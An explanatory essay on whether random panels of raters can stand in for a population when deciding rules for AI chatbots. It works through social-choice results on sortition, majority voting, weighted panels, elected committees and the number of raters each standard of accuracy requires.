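# Can a random panel of raters stand in for a population on rules for AI behaviour, and how many raters are enough?

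## Panels, rules and the question of how many

Companies that build AI systems such as chatbots rely on people's judgements to decide how those systems should behave, for example whether a chatbot should give medical advice or how bluntly it should correct a user's factual mistakes. A person who votes on, ranks or scores such behaviour is a rater (many papers say "annotator"), and the raters whose votes decide a matter form a panel. Hardly any panel includes everyone affected by the outcome, so the panel stands in for a larger group, which raises the questions of how well it does that and how big it has to be. Social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions, has some exact answers, though most of that work concerns committees and citizens' assemblies rather than chatbots.

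### Three uses of panels

Most raters compare answers from a language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot. The model first learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing. Its developer then has it produce two or more answers to the same request, and raters pick the one they prefer. The developer usually uses many such choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict what raters would choose, and adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score well on that prediction. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) reviewed the public documents on six families of models from five companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The companies were fairly open about what they asked raters to do, but much less open about how they selected and trained them.

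The panels in this work are tiny. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) reports that three to five raters per item is common practice. Dataset builders then merge the answers into one label, often before anyone else sees them. Among the datasets behind *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), one had three to five skilled raters for each pair of responses, and another had a single rater for most pairs. The Community Alignment dataset, introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), drew on 3,603 people in five countries, with a median of 67 comparisons each. Such large totals can mislead, because what matters for any one decision is the number of people who voted on it, referred to here as k.

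A reward model makes k harder to determine. It generalises from each comparison to similar ones, so a chatbot's habit of apologising too much may come from the labels of hundreds of raters, no two of whom saw the same pair of answers. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) handles this by treating the whole set of labels as one random sample of people paired with questions, which stands in for how everyone would answer every question.

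These people vary a good deal. The major companies employ full-time annotators, as *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes, and ChatGPT occasionally shows users two responses and asks them to choose. Volunteers do much the same on the public site Chatbot Arena. Still, many preference judgements come from a very small pool, sometimes the developer's own staff, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). Published research describes raters only partially. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) examined 2,667 rating tasks in 1,603 papers on language technology. The papers gave some account of recruitment for 90.4% of the tasks, but reported how well the raters knew the language for only 24.0% and whether they had any training for only 18.7%. Kunilovskaya and colleagues point out that a team may have trained its raters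 without reporting it. Even so, a reader cannot judge whom a panel could represent when such details are missing.

Surveys use raters differently, asking them about the rules themselves or about responses that reveal a rule. Developers now write many of these rules down. OpenAI's are in its Model Spec, which the company's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes as covering both background values and explicit rules. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a model judges its own answers against a written list of principles and learns from those judgements. Who votes on the principles matters a good deal, because a single one can steer a very large number of machine judgements that no rater sees, and Chalkidis finds developers relying more and more on model-generated data of this kind. Each company has surveyed about a thousand people. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic had Americans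 vote on rules for a chatbot and add their own, and in OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), participants in 19 countries ranked example responses.

In a citizens' assembly, about 40 to 100 people meet, hear evidence, argue and vote. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* defines an assembly as members of the public chosen by random sampling to reflect the demographic make-up of the wider population. In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends on how their local government should use AI and approved 35 of more than 50 proposals, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. A Swiss assembly in 2025 also had 40 members. The EPFL AI Center reports that its organisers started from 7,000 randomly selected addresses and that the members agreed on 20 proposals about privacy, transparency and human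 control.

Neither assembly decided how a particular model should answer its users. Meta sponsored a forum that came closer, since its members discussed the principles that should guide AI chatbots. BIT, a British research consultancy, ran it with a Stanford laboratory. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) goes much further, proposing that an assembly representative of humanity set the speed at which the most advanced AI develops, but nobody has convened such an assembly.

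### The terms

Here, a rule is a statement about how an AI system should behave that a panel either accepts or rejects. Papers on social choice call this an issue. One example is "AI should not give advice", which came from a participant in Anthropic's vote and found little support. An instruction such as "be as polite as the situation calls for" has to become one or more yes-or-no statements before anyone can count votes on it.

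The population is the group whose preferences the panel should match. It could be the adults of one country, the users of one product or everyone alive. The mathematics doesn't determine which group to choose, and a panel that represents a product's users well may be a poor substitute for everyone.

The minority share, p, is the fraction of the population on the less popular side of a rule, so it is never more than one half. If 70% of people want a rule and 30% do not, or the reverse, p is 0.3. The margin is the distance between the support for a rule and one half, here 20 percentage points. If the whole population votes and the majority wins, the fraction of people who get a decision they did not want is p, and no other decision on that rule would make this fraction smaller.

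A draw is random if every set of k people in the population has the same chance of becoming the panel. This is a stricter condition than giving each person the same chance. Suppose a developer tosses a coin to choose between two towns of the same size and takes everyone in the chosen town as its panel. Each resident has a one-half chance of being selected, but no panel can include people from both towns, so if the towns disagree, every possible panel is lopsided.

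Sortition, the practice of choosing decision-makers by lot, goes back to democratic Athens, where citizens filled most public offices that way. The Irish assembly of 2016 to 2018 is perhaps the best-known present-day example. In it, 100 randomly selected citizens considered abortion, ageing and climate change, and a national referendum on abortion followed (Brustle, Fioravanti and colleagues, 2025, *The Panel Complexity of Sortition*). In *Representative Committees of Peers*, Meir, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz (2021) call the simplest version k-sortition, in which k randomly drawn people decide every rule by majority vote. Their theorem on random panels covers this version.

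### Why the size of the population hardly matters

A hundred randomly chosen raters can represent a country nearly as well as they can represent a town, though many people find this hard to believe. A bowl of 10,000 thoroughly mixed balls, 40% red and 60% white, illustrates why. Each ball is a person and its colour is that person's answer on one rule, so p, the proportion of red balls, is 0.4.

Someone draws 100 balls without looking. The number of red ones will seldom be exactly 40. It might be 37 or 45, and the typical size of the miss (the standard deviation, for those who know the term) is, as a share of the draw,

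√(p(1 − p) / k) × √((n − k) / (n − 1)),

where n is the number of balls in the bowl. With k at 100 the first factor comes to 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points. The population enters only through the second factor, and for a bowl of 10,000 that factor is 0.995. Swap in a bowl of a million balls, still 40% red, and it is 0.99995. Multiplying by either number changes next to nothing.

The table gives the typical miss, in percentage points, which follows from the formula for a bowl that is 40% red.

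| Balls in the bowl | Draw of 25 | Draw of 100 | Draw of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.7 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| 10,000 | 9.8 | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| 1 million | 9.8 | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| 1 billion | 9.8 | 4.9 | 2.4 |

The miss shrinks fast across a row, as the draw gets larger, but barely changes down a column once the bowl is much larger than the draw. The first ball drawn has a 40% chance of being red however many balls are in the bowl, and the next has very nearly the same chance. The size of the bowl matters only because drawn balls are not put back. In a small bowl, each red ball drawn leaves noticeably fewer reds behind, which makes later draws more likely to be white and pulls the share of reds drawn back towards the true share. A panel of a given size is therefore slightly more accurate when the population is small. The gain is large enough to matter only when the panel is a sizeable part of the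 population, as with 400 balls out of 1,000, and the miss falls to zero when the panel includes everybody.

The miss shrinks with the square root of the number of balls drawn, so halving it takes four times as many balls. A draw of 1,000 from a very large bowl misses by about 1.5 points, compared with 4.9 for a draw of 100. The size of the bowl hardly matters once it is very large, so pollsters can question about a thousand people in a country of five million or three hundred million and get much the same accuracy.

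The argument depends heavily on the balls being well mixed. A sample drawn only from the top layer is informative only about that layer, however many balls it contains. A panel that votes has an easier task than a poll because it only has to determine whether red balls are the majority, not estimate their share to within a point or two. How hard that is depends on the size of the majority as well as on k.

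### What there is to find out

The panel sizes in use have different origins. People who build datasets habitually use three to five raters, while opinion surveys commonly use a thousand respondents. American juries nearly always have twelve members, a number that a Welsh king chose in 725 to match the Apostles, according to a story Brustle and colleagues repeat. Larger panels cost more and smaller ones represent the population less accurately. Brustle and colleagues say that, as far as they know, nobody before them had systematically studied how to balance cost against accuracy.

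Whether a random panel can stand in for a population depends on three questions. The first, which is mathematical, is how close the majority decisions of a randomly drawn panel come to those of the whole population. The second is what "close" should mean, because a developer that wants few people to end up with unwanted decisions overall may need a different number of raters from one that wants to get each rule right. The third is whether the mathematical assumptions hold in practice. The mathematics assumes a random draw, a list of yes-or-no rules fixed beforehand, preferences on one rule that do not depend on what is decided about another, and votes that express what people actually want. A panel can fail to meet any of these assumptions, and adding raters will not necessarily help.

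All three assume that the panel's job is to match what the population prefers, not to find the right answer. The Condorcet jury theorem, a classic result about voting, is about finding the right answer. If each voter has a noisy signal about which option is correct, and the signals are right more often than not, the majority of a large enough group will almost certainly pick the correct option. Meir and colleagues use a similar argument but replace the correct option with the population's majority preference. By their measure, a panel does well if it decides as the population would have, even if that decision is unwise.

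For some rules, what most people want seems the proper target. It is at least a reasonable guide to whether a chatbot should volunteer its opinion on an election, a question with no correct answer to check against. But the safe dose of a medicine is a matter of fact, and a panel that reproduced a popular mistake about it would not help the patient. Brustle and colleagues take a further aim from the political scientist James Fishkin, who held that an assembly should approximate what the entire population would decide if all of it deliberated. That decision may match neither what people prefer today nor what is correct. Developers do not treat majority preference as decisive either. After its survey, OpenAI adopted some of the changes that participants' answers suggested, postponed others, and set some aside on principle or because they were not feasible.

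## The bound for a random panel voting on many rules

Meir and colleagues begin with a table that has one row for each person in the population and one column for each rule. A cell holds a 1 if that person wants that rule and a 0 if they don't. The full table determines the result of a vote by the whole population, but nobody ever sees it, because filling it in would mean asking everyone about every rule. A small example has five people and three rules for a chatbot: it may swear if the user does, it corrects factual mistakes unprompted, and it suggests a doctor whenever the user mentions a symptom.

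| Person | May swear | Corrects mistakes | Suggests a doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bram | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cleo | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Dev | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Elsa | 0 | 1 | 0 |

An outcome is also a row of zeros and ones. Each person's cost is the number of rules on which their row differs from the outcome, and the social cost is the total over all five people. If everyone votes, they reject swearing by 3 to 2, accept corrections by 4 to 1 and reject the doctor rule by 4 to 1. Two people disagree with the outcome on the first rule and one on each of the others, so the social cost is 4. No other outcome has a lower social cost, because the total is the sum of the disagreements in each column, and siding with the majority minimises the disagreements in each one.

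If Ada, Cleo and Dev decide for all five, they accept swearing by 2 to 1 and otherwise decide as the whole group would. Three people now dislike the swearing decision, so the social cost rises to 5, which is 1.25 times the lowest possible cost of 4. Of the ten possible panels of three, only the three that include both Ada and Dev get the swearing rule wrong. The expected social cost of a random panel is therefore 4.3, which makes the social-cost ratio 1.075.

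A guarantee has to cover tables that nobody has seen. Meir and colleagues therefore look for the table on which the ratio is highest, whatever the number of people and rules and whatever the pattern of answers. (If everyone agrees on everything the lowest possible cost is zero, but then the panel cannot go wrong either, and they set the ratio to 1.)

### A single rule

Suppose a population of n people votes on one rule, with a fraction p on the less popular side. If the panel sides with the majority, pn people get a decision they did not want. If it sides with the minority, (1 − p)n people do. Write P for the probability that the panel picks the minority side. The expected social cost is

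(1 − P) × pn + P × (1 − p)n = pn + P × (1 − 2p)n,

and dividing by pn, the cost of a vote by everyone, gives

ratio = 1 + P × (1 − 2p)/p.

The panel's size affects only P. The other factor, (1 − 2p)/p, is the extra loss from a wrong decision divided by the loss that would remain even if everyone voted.

The smallest panel is one random person who decides everything. That person belongs to the minority with probability p, so P equals p and the ratio is 2 − 2p. The ratio approaches 2 as the minority shrinks, even though a random person is then almost certain to choose what the majority wants. If one person in a population of a million dissents, a vote by everyone leaves one person unhappy. A random decider is the dissenter once in a million draws, but that draw leaves nearly a million people unhappy, which adds about one unhappy person on average. The expected total is about two, twice the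 number under a vote by everyone. In a population of n people, the exact maximum ratio is 2 − 2/n.

A second rater doesn't help at all. The two either agree or toss a coin, and the chance of ending up on the minority side is still p. With three raters an error needs at least two from the minority, which in a large population happens with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³, or p²(3 − 2p). Put into the formula, this gives

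ratio = 1 + p(3 − 2p)(1 − 2p).

Setting the derivative to zero shows that the ratio peaks at 1.316, when p = (4 − √7)/6, or about 0.226. So three randomly drawn people deciding for a population of any size cause, on average, at most about 32% more unwanted decisions than a vote by everyone would.

### Why near-ties do little harm

A panel is most likely to err on rules that split the population almost evenly, where an error matters least. The formula gives these values for a panel of 101 raters and a large population.

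| Minority share | Chance that the panel picks the minority side | Extra people unhappy if it does, per 100 | Social-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 42% | 2 | 1.017 |
| 46% | 21% | 8 | 1.036 |
| 40% | 2.1% | 20 | 1.010 |
| 30% | about 1 in 77,000 | 40 | 1.00002 |

When 49% of people are in the minority on a rule, the panel is not much better than a coin flip at finding the majority view, but a wrong decision disappoints only 51 people in every hundred instead of 49. With a 30% minority, a wrong decision would be more serious, disappointing 70 instead of 30, but it almost never happens. The worst case lies in between, where errors are still fairly common and each one disappoints noticeably more people than the right decision would. For 101 raters, it occurs when the minority is about 46%.

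This depends on what one counts. An error rate of 42% would alarm someone who wanted the panel to get every rule right, but it barely shows in the social-cost ratio. A ratio near 1 means that using a panel instead of the whole population adds little to the number of people who get decisions they did not want. It doesn't mean that the panel accepts the same rules as the population would.

### From one rule to any number

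A panel usually votes on more than one rule. Its errors add up as the list gets longer, but the unavoidable loss also grows, and the worst-case ratio stays the same. Meir and colleagues prove this in a short lemma.

Let R be the highest possible ratio for one rule. For any table, let b(j) be the cost of a vote by everyone on rule j, and let a(j) be the expected cost of the panel's decision on that rule. By definition, a(j) is at most R × b(j) for every rule. Summed over the list, the panel's total expected cost is therefore at most R times the total cost of a vote by everyone, so the ratio for the whole list is at most R. The ratio can equal R when every column is a copy of the worst column for one rule, because copying that column multiplies both totals by the same factor.

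The same people vote on every rule, so their votes on different rules may be related. Someone who dislikes swearing may well dislike sarcasm too. The lemma still holds, because expectations add even when votes are related. It would also hold if a fresh panel voted on each rule, which is closer to how dataset builders work, as long as each panel was a random draw of the same size.

For a real list of rules, the ratio will usually be lower than R because it is an average of the separate rules' ratios, weighted by their unavoidable costs. Four rules with the minority shares in the table above have a joint ratio of 1.018, which exceeds 1 by about half as much as in the worst case.

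A shared panel does change how errors are distributed across rules. If all the columns are identical, the panel gets either every rule right or every rule wrong. The guarantee covers only the average over possible draws, so an individual panel can still be terrible. *Can a Few Decide for Many?* (Caragiannis, Micha and Peters, 2024) gives an extreme example in which exactly k people hold one view, everyone else holds the opposite view, and the draw selects those k people. In a town of 10,000 with a panel of 100, the social cost would be 99 times the lowest possible. That draw is extremely unlikely, but purely random selection cannot rule it out.

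### How fast the ratio falls

For panels of any size k, Meir and colleagues prove that the ratio is at most 1 + 3.639/√k, and that for some tables it is at least 1 + 0.317/√k − 2/k. Caragiannis and colleagues, who extend the analysis to panels choosing among many options, call these bounds almost tight. That is right about the square root, which appears in both bounds, but the constants on the 1/√k terms differ by a factor of more than 11.

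The upper bound starts from the bowl of balls. The number of minority members on the panel behaves like the number of red balls in a draw of k, with pk expected, and the panel errs only if at least k/2 turn up (exactly k/2 being a tie). A standard inequality due to Hoeffding limits how often a draw strays that far. Here it gives

P ≤ exp(−k(1 − 2p)²/2).

Meir and colleagues put this into the formula for the ratio. If p is at least 1/6, then 1/p is at most 6, so the ratio exceeds 1 by at most 6t × exp(−kt²/2), where t = 1 − 2p. This expression is largest at t = 1/√k, where it equals 6 × exp(−1/2)/√k, or about 3.639/√k.

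For smaller minorities, 1/p can be very large and the argument fails. The proof then uses Chebyshev's inequality, a cruder tool that needs only the variance of the count. It limits P to 4p(1 − p)/(k(1 − 2p)²). The p in the numerator cancels the 1/p, and the excess is at most 5/k. This is smaller than 3.639/√k for k ≥ 2, so the first case sets the bound. The bound also holds for k = 1, because a single random decider never exceeds 2.

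One bad table is enough to show that no much better bound is possible. Meir and colleagues choose a rule on which the minority's share of the population, p, falls short of half by 1/(2√k), one standard deviation of the panel's vote share. By the normal approximation, the minority wins the panel vote with a probability of about 0.159. Its win increases disagreement by a fraction (1 − 2p)/p, which is about 2/√k, and multiplying this by the probability gives 0.317/√k. The term 2/k covers the approximation error. The proof requires a population of at least 2(k + 1)² people, about two million for a panel of 1,001, and the bound exceeds 1 only for panels of 40 or more raters.

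For a given panel size, the formula gives the worst case directly, so neither bound is needed. For a large population, P is a sum of binomial probabilities, and a numerical search over p gives the third column below. Only the first two values in that column appear in the paper, and the rest are calculated from its formula.

| Panel size k | Worst minority share | Highest possible ratio | Proved upper bound |
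|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | close to 0 | 2 | 4.639 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 1.316 | 3.101 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 1.218 | 2.627 |
| 11 | 0.37 | 1.130 | 2.097 |
| 25 | 0.42 | 1.079 | 1.728 |
| 101 | 0.46 | 1.036 | 1.362 |
| 1,001 | 0.49 | 1.011 | 1.115 |

For large panels, the highest ratio is close to 1 + 0.34/√k, so the lower bound's constant, 0.317, is nearly right and the upper bound's constant is roughly ten times too large. The upper bound is loose for two reasons. Its proof replaces 1/p with 6, which triples the estimate because 1/p is near 2 at the worst p, which is near one half. The proof also uses Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a bound of 0.61 on the error probability at a margin where the true probability is about 0.16.

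Anyone who plans with the published upper bound would conclude that a panel of 11 might more than double the number of unwanted decisions, when the real worst case is an increase of 13%. They would need almost 800 raters for the upper bound to guarantee an increase of no more than 13%. The theorem is useful for showing the general relationship, in which the increase shrinks in proportion to 1/√k for any population and any number of rules. Meir and colleagues also use that relationship to find the best panel size when every answer has a price. The exact formula is much better for calculating actual numbers.

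For any given table, at least one panel must do at least as well as this average, but finding that panel would require knowing the table.

### Weighting the members

Some members of a random panel resemble many people in the population and others hardly anyone, but giving each member one vote ignores this difference. Meir and colleagues examine a weighted version, in which each person in the population gives one unit of weight to the panel member whose answers are closest to their own, split equally if there is a tie. The panel then decides each rule by weighted majority.

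This works very well with a single rule. As long as the panel contains at least one person from each side, everyone in the majority gives their weight to a member who agrees with them, and the majority wins. The panel errs only if all k members come from the minority, which has a probability of at most p to the power k. The worst ratio falls from 1.316 to 1.037 for three members, and from 1.130 to about 1.00003 for eleven. But when there is only one rule, finding out which side each person is closest to requires finding out what each person thinks of the rule, which more or less amounts to a vote by everyone.

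Several rules are more interesting, because the weights then have to serve for all of them at once. For a restricted class of tables, in which the rules have equal support and a random person's answers to them are unrelated, Meir and colleagues prove that with m rules the ratio is at most

1 + m × 2^(m+1) × exp(−k/(2m)^m).

The exponential is encouraging, but it only starts to shrink once k exceeds (2m)^m. This threshold is 16 for two rules, 100,000 for five, and about ten trillion for ten, which is more than the world's population.

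This is only an upper bound, but a second result of theirs shows that weighting really can do damage on long lists. Suppose that three quarters of the population are scattered, each wanting their own random 1% of a very long list of proposed rules. The remaining quarter, the uniform group, all want the same rules, slightly fewer than 1% of the list. Two scattered people disagree on nearly 2% of the list, because their choices barely overlap. A scattered person and a member of the uniform group disagree on slightly less, because the uniform group wants slightly fewer rules. So once one member of the uniform group is on the panel, that member is the closest match for nearly everybody, collects almost all of the weight and dictates every decision.

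The best outcome would be to reject every rule, which leaves each person without the 1% they wanted. Under the dictated outcome, the scattered majority also get rules that only the uniform quarter wanted, so the share of rules decided against their wishes nearly doubles. By taking this example to its limit, Meir and colleagues show that the worst-case ratio of a weighted panel is at least 9/8, however many members it has. They keep the scattered group at three quarters to get one bound that covers every panel size, but their expression allows a worse ratio for large panels. With 101 members and 95% of people in the scattered group, it gives about 1.89, hardly better than one random person deciding alone.

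Meir and colleagues point out that a plain random panel of 1,000 has a ratio below 9/8 even by the loose upper bound. By the exact formula, 13 raters are enough. No survey would look quite like this example, but the mechanism behind it is familiar. People with idiosyncratic views can all find that the same bland or well-organised bloc is their least bad match, even though they don't share its views.

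### In what sense nothing does better

The same information could also be used to spread each person's weight over several panel members, or to favour people close to the average in the draw. Meir and colleagues prove that no such variation has a better worst case than the plain random panel. Their theorem covers every procedure that chooses k people and their voting method using only the number of rules on which each pair of people disagrees, and then decides each rule separately.

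The proof uses a table in which every two people disagree on exactly the same number of rules. Such a table exists for any population and any minority share, though it needs a column for every possible ordering of the population, which for ten people already means 3,628,800 rules. On this table it is useless to know who resembles whom, so a procedure that treats people alike can only pick its panel at random. (Procedures that favour particular people gain nothing, since averaging over all ways of swapping the names never raises the worst ratio.)

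The remaining question is how the panel should vote. Changing every 0 in the table to a 1 and every 1 to a 0 leaves the disagreements between people the same, so the procedure has to work the same way on both tables. Accepting a rule on two votes out of five, for example, helps on the table where most people want the rules and hurts at least as much on its mirror image. Simple majority has the lowest average loss over the two tables, so any other method must do at least as badly as simple majority on one of them.

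The theorem covers only the worst case on enormously long lists, so it does not show that random panels are best in general. Even in that case, other procedures may match the plain panel, and better ones may well exist for short lists or for populations with a known structure. Meir and colleagues say that a draw balanced by demographic group can do better on some tables if the groups' preferences differ. The theorem also leaves out panels that decide on packages, such as one that accepts its three most popular rules and rejects the rest. Some restriction is unavoidable, because a procedure with access to everyone's answers could pick any one person, ignore that person's answers and announce the result of a vote by everyone, and it would count as a perfect panel of one.

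### Jurors and elected committees

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), Condorcet's jury theorem requires that jurors are right more often than not and that whether one juror is right is statistically independent of whether another is. The entry gives reasons to doubt that jurors are independent. Even jurors who never speak to each other hear the same witnesses, use the same concepts and sit in the same hot room, and evidence that misleads one of them will probably mislead the others.

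A random panel doesn't have this difficulty, because its independence comes from random selection. If the whole population has read the same misleading article, that changes p, but the draw is still random given p.

The theorems also treat close calls differently. *Stay away from fair coins* (Paroush, 1998) showed that jurors must be better than a coin by at least some fixed amount. In its counterexample, each new juror is better than a coin by an ever smaller amount, and the majority never becomes more reliable than the first juror. Meir and colleagues need no such condition because they count unhappy people instead of wrong verdicts. If 49.9% of a population oppose a rule, a random panel of 1,001 will reject it about 47% of the time. But rejecting it leaves 50.1% of the population unhappy instead of 49.9%, so the panel's social cost is on average only 1.002 times the minimum.

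A panel could be elected instead of drawn by lot. In *Evaluating Committees for Representative Democracies*, Jaworski and Skowron study elected committees that, like the random panel, decide yes-or-no rules by majority. Each voter ranks the candidates by how many rules they agree on, and an election method uses the rankings to choose the committee. Jaworski and Skowron prove that every such method can be arbitrarily bad for committees of three or more.

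Their smallest example has one voter, who wants all three rules, and five candidates, who each want only one. One candidate wants the first rule, one wants the second, and three want the third. The voter agrees with each candidate on exactly one rule, so may rank them in any order. Whichever three places in the ranking the election method picks, some order puts one supporter of each rule in them. That committee rejects every rule by 2 to 1, whereas the three candidates who want the third rule would have passed it. In a larger version, the ratio of social costs is infinite because the elected committee makes many decisions the voter doesn't want, while another available committee would have made none. The rankings show how much a candidate agrees with a voter but not on which rules, and the result of a majority vote depends on which rules the members support.

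A lottery over the population avoids the problem because it doesn't infer rules from rankings. But the comparison is slightly unfair to elections. As Caragiannis and colleagues note, the candidates in this model are a separate group from the voters, so even the best available committee may match the voters poorly. The theorem also covers only methods that don't use chance, and only their worst case. If a society consists of two camps with opposite views on everything, Jaworski and Skowron find that electing the candidates who win the most head-to-head contests always produces the best available committee. A simpler method that counts only first choices can do very badly in the same society. If the larger camp all vote for one favourite, the candidates for the other seats are tied at zero votes, and those seats may go to the smaller camp.

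Their simulations, mostly with 500 voters, 100 candidates and committees of 31, gave less dramatic results, and the better method depended on the number of camps. A random panel of 31 has a worst-case ratio of about 1.07. That ratio compares the panel with a vote by everyone, whereas the simulations report average satisfaction, so the two sets of results do not show how often a lottery would beat an election in practice.

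### What the proof assumes

The theorem assumes little about the population. It holds for any number of people and rules, whether or not people influence one another, and whether they split evenly on a rule or hardly at all. Its main assumptions are about how the panel is drawn, the list of rules and what a vote means.

- The panel is a random draw from the population, and everyone drawn votes. Without this, the formula for P fails. If the raters come from a pool with different views, the pool's split determines how often the panel errs while the population's split determines what the errors cost, and no bound that uses only k can connect the two.
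- Nobody chooses the rules with an eye to who is on the panel. The list may still be unwritten at the time of the draw, which Meir and colleagues count as an advantage of drawing at random. But someone who knew the members' views could fill the list with just those rules on which they are out of step with the population.
- Each rule is a yes-or-no matter, and the rules are separable, meaning that what a person wants on one does not depend on how the others turn out. Otherwise there would be no single table of zeros and ones to start from, and costs could not simply be added up rule by rule. Meir and colleagues leave interdependent rules to future work.
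- Members vote for what they want. A plain random panel gives them no reason to do otherwise, because nobody can affect the draw and a vote for the side one prefers can never hurt that side. Weighted panels lack this property, since people may gain influence by misreporting their views. The proof takes for granted that members have a view on each rule and that their vote expresses it.
- Every disagreement counts the same, whoever has it and whatever it is about. Someone who finds a rule slightly annoying adds as much to the social cost as someone whom it puts in danger. Jaworski and Skowron did try unequal weights in their simulations, including voters who cared about only a tenth of the rules, and the election methods that had done well before still did well. Their weights were random, though, so the simulations did not cover a case in which the people on the losing side are consistently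 the ones who care most.

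## How many raters are enough, by three standards

For the same list of 75 rules, 57 raters may be enough, or 1,463, or more than 36,000, depending on what the panel has to achieve. A developer may want few unwanted decisions on average, may want every rule decided as the population would decide it, or may mainly want to avoid drawing a panel that disagrees with the population on most of the list. All the figures below assume a random draw, because adding raters does not correct a skewed pool.

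### Few unwanted decisions on average

The worst-case table applies to this standard. By the exact formula behind the table, 17 raters keep the expected increase in unwanted decisions below 10%, 57 keep it below 5%, and about 1,200 keep it below 1%. With the usual three to five raters, the expected increase can reach 32% for three and 22% for five.

These panel sizes are enough even for the worst possible split, and most lists of rules need fewer raters. A panel of 17 adds about 5% to the unwanted decisions if every rule splits the population 70–30, and less than 1% if every rule splits it 80–20.

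A developer that sets dozens of small matters of style, such as how often a chatbot uses bullet points, could reasonably settle for this standard. The panel will get some decisions wrong, but mostly where the population is almost evenly split. The standard works poorly when one rule matters far more than the rest, because a panel can do well on average and still get that rule wrong.

### Every rule decided as the population would decide it

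Suppose there are m rules, and on each of them the population's support differs from one half by at least ε (the margin). The panel can only get a rule wrong if its own vote share misses the population's share by ε or more. Hoeffding's inequality, which also applies when people are drawn without being put back, limits the chance of such a miss to exp(−2kε²) for each rule. The chance of at least one error somewhere on the list is no greater than the sum of the separate chances, which is at most m × exp(−2kε²). Requiring this to be no more than δ, the failure chance the developer will accept, and solving for k gives

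k ≥ ln(m/δ) / (2ε²).

For 75 rules and a failure chance of 5%, ln(m/δ) is 7.31. The table gives the panel sizes needed when no rule divides the population more evenly than the stated split. The last column uses exact binomial probabilities instead of Hoeffding's inequality, but still adds up the chances of failure over the rules.

| Closest split on the list | Raters by the formula | Raters by binomial probabilities |
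|---|---|---|
| 70–30 | 92 | about 60 |
| 60–40 | 366 | about 250 |
| 55–45 | 1,463 | about 1,020 |
| 51–49 | 36,566 | about 25,700 |

The formula gives enough raters, but roughly 40 to 50% more than necessary. Even the last column is conservative, because adding up the chances of error treats errors on different rules as if they never coincided.

Adding rules requires few extra raters. At a 60–40 split, going from 75 rules to 150 adds 35 raters, and lowering the failure chance from 5% to 1% adds about 80. The margin matters much more, since halving it quadruples the panel. If even one of the rules split the population 50.1–49.9, the formula would require more than three and a half million raters, and a country with fewer people than that would do better to ask everyone. Such an effort would be hard to justify, because a wrong decision on a near-tie does little harm.

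There is also a practical difficulty, which is that nobody knows the margins before the vote. The formula becomes more useful when run backwards. If the failure chance has to cover misses in both directions, m is replaced by 2m, and the guarantee becomes that every panel share lies within

ε = √(ln(2m/δ) / (2k))

of the population's share. For 75 rules and 1,000 raters, that is 6.3 percentage points. The developer can then treat a rule as settled if the panel's support for it is above 56.3% or below 43.7%, and report everything in between as too close to call. With a chance of at least 95%, all the settled rules are settled correctly, and the developer needed no guess about the margins.

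Brustle and colleagues prove a stronger statement of this kind. They consider any list of features that can be placed on a scale from 0 to 1, such as age, income or how strongly someone supports a rule. They call a panel ε-representative of a feature if the Wasserstein distance between the feature's distribution on the panel and its distribution in the population is at most ε. This is also called the earth mover's distance. If the two distributions were sets of earth heaps along a line, with the same total amount of earth, the distance would be the least work, in earth times distance carried, needed to turn one set into the other.

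For a yes-or-no rule, the earth mover's distance is the difference between the percentages of the panel and the population that approve. On a graded scale, it also reflects differences that the averages miss. Suppose half the population hates a rule (0) and half loves it (1), while every panel member is lukewarm (0.5). The averages are equal, but the earth mover's distance is 0.5.

A random panel is ε-representative of ℓ features at once, with a failure chance of at most δ, if its size is of the order of

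(ln ℓ + ln(1/δ)) / ε².

The number of raters needed doesn't depend on the size of the population here either. Brustle and colleagues first show that drawing people without replacement does at least as well on average as drawing them with replacement, where the expected distance is known to be small. They then use a second inequality to show that large departures from that average are exponentially unlikely, and add up the chances of failure over all the features. Because the constants are large, the proof taken literally calls for about 11,700 raters to represent 75 features to within 0.1 with a 5% chance of failure, whereas about 400 are enough if only the averages have to match. Brustle and colleagues note that Hoeffding's inequality is sufficient for averages, so the simple formula is enough for yes-or-no votes. Their result is useful when the spread of opinion matters as well.

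### The chance of an unusual panel

How people's answers to different rules are related greatly affects a single panel's results, but it doesn't change the expected cost or the formula for getting every rule right.

In this example, a random panel of 101 raters judges 100 rules, each of which splits the population 55–45. On any one rule, the panel has about a 16% chance of siding with the minority. That chance is the same in three populations that differ in how people's answers to different rules are related. In the first, the answers are unrelated, so a person's answer on one rule doesn't help predict their answer on another. In the second, the same 55% of people are in the majority on every rule. The third lies between these two. Its rules fall into ten groups of ten, people divide the same way on every rule in a group, and answers in different groups are unrelated.

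| Answers to the 100 rules | Rules wrong on average | Typical spread around the average | Chance of no errors | Chance that more than half are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 15.6 | 3.6 | about 1 in 24 million | practically zero |
| Ten groups of ten | 15.6 | 11.5 | 18% | 0.2% |
| Identical | 15.6 | 36 | 84% | 16% |

In every row, a vote by everyone would leave the average person with 45 unwanted decisions, and using a panel instead would add 1.6 on average. But when answers are unrelated, nearly every panel adds between 1 and 2.5, whereas when they are identical, five panels in six add none and the rest add 10.

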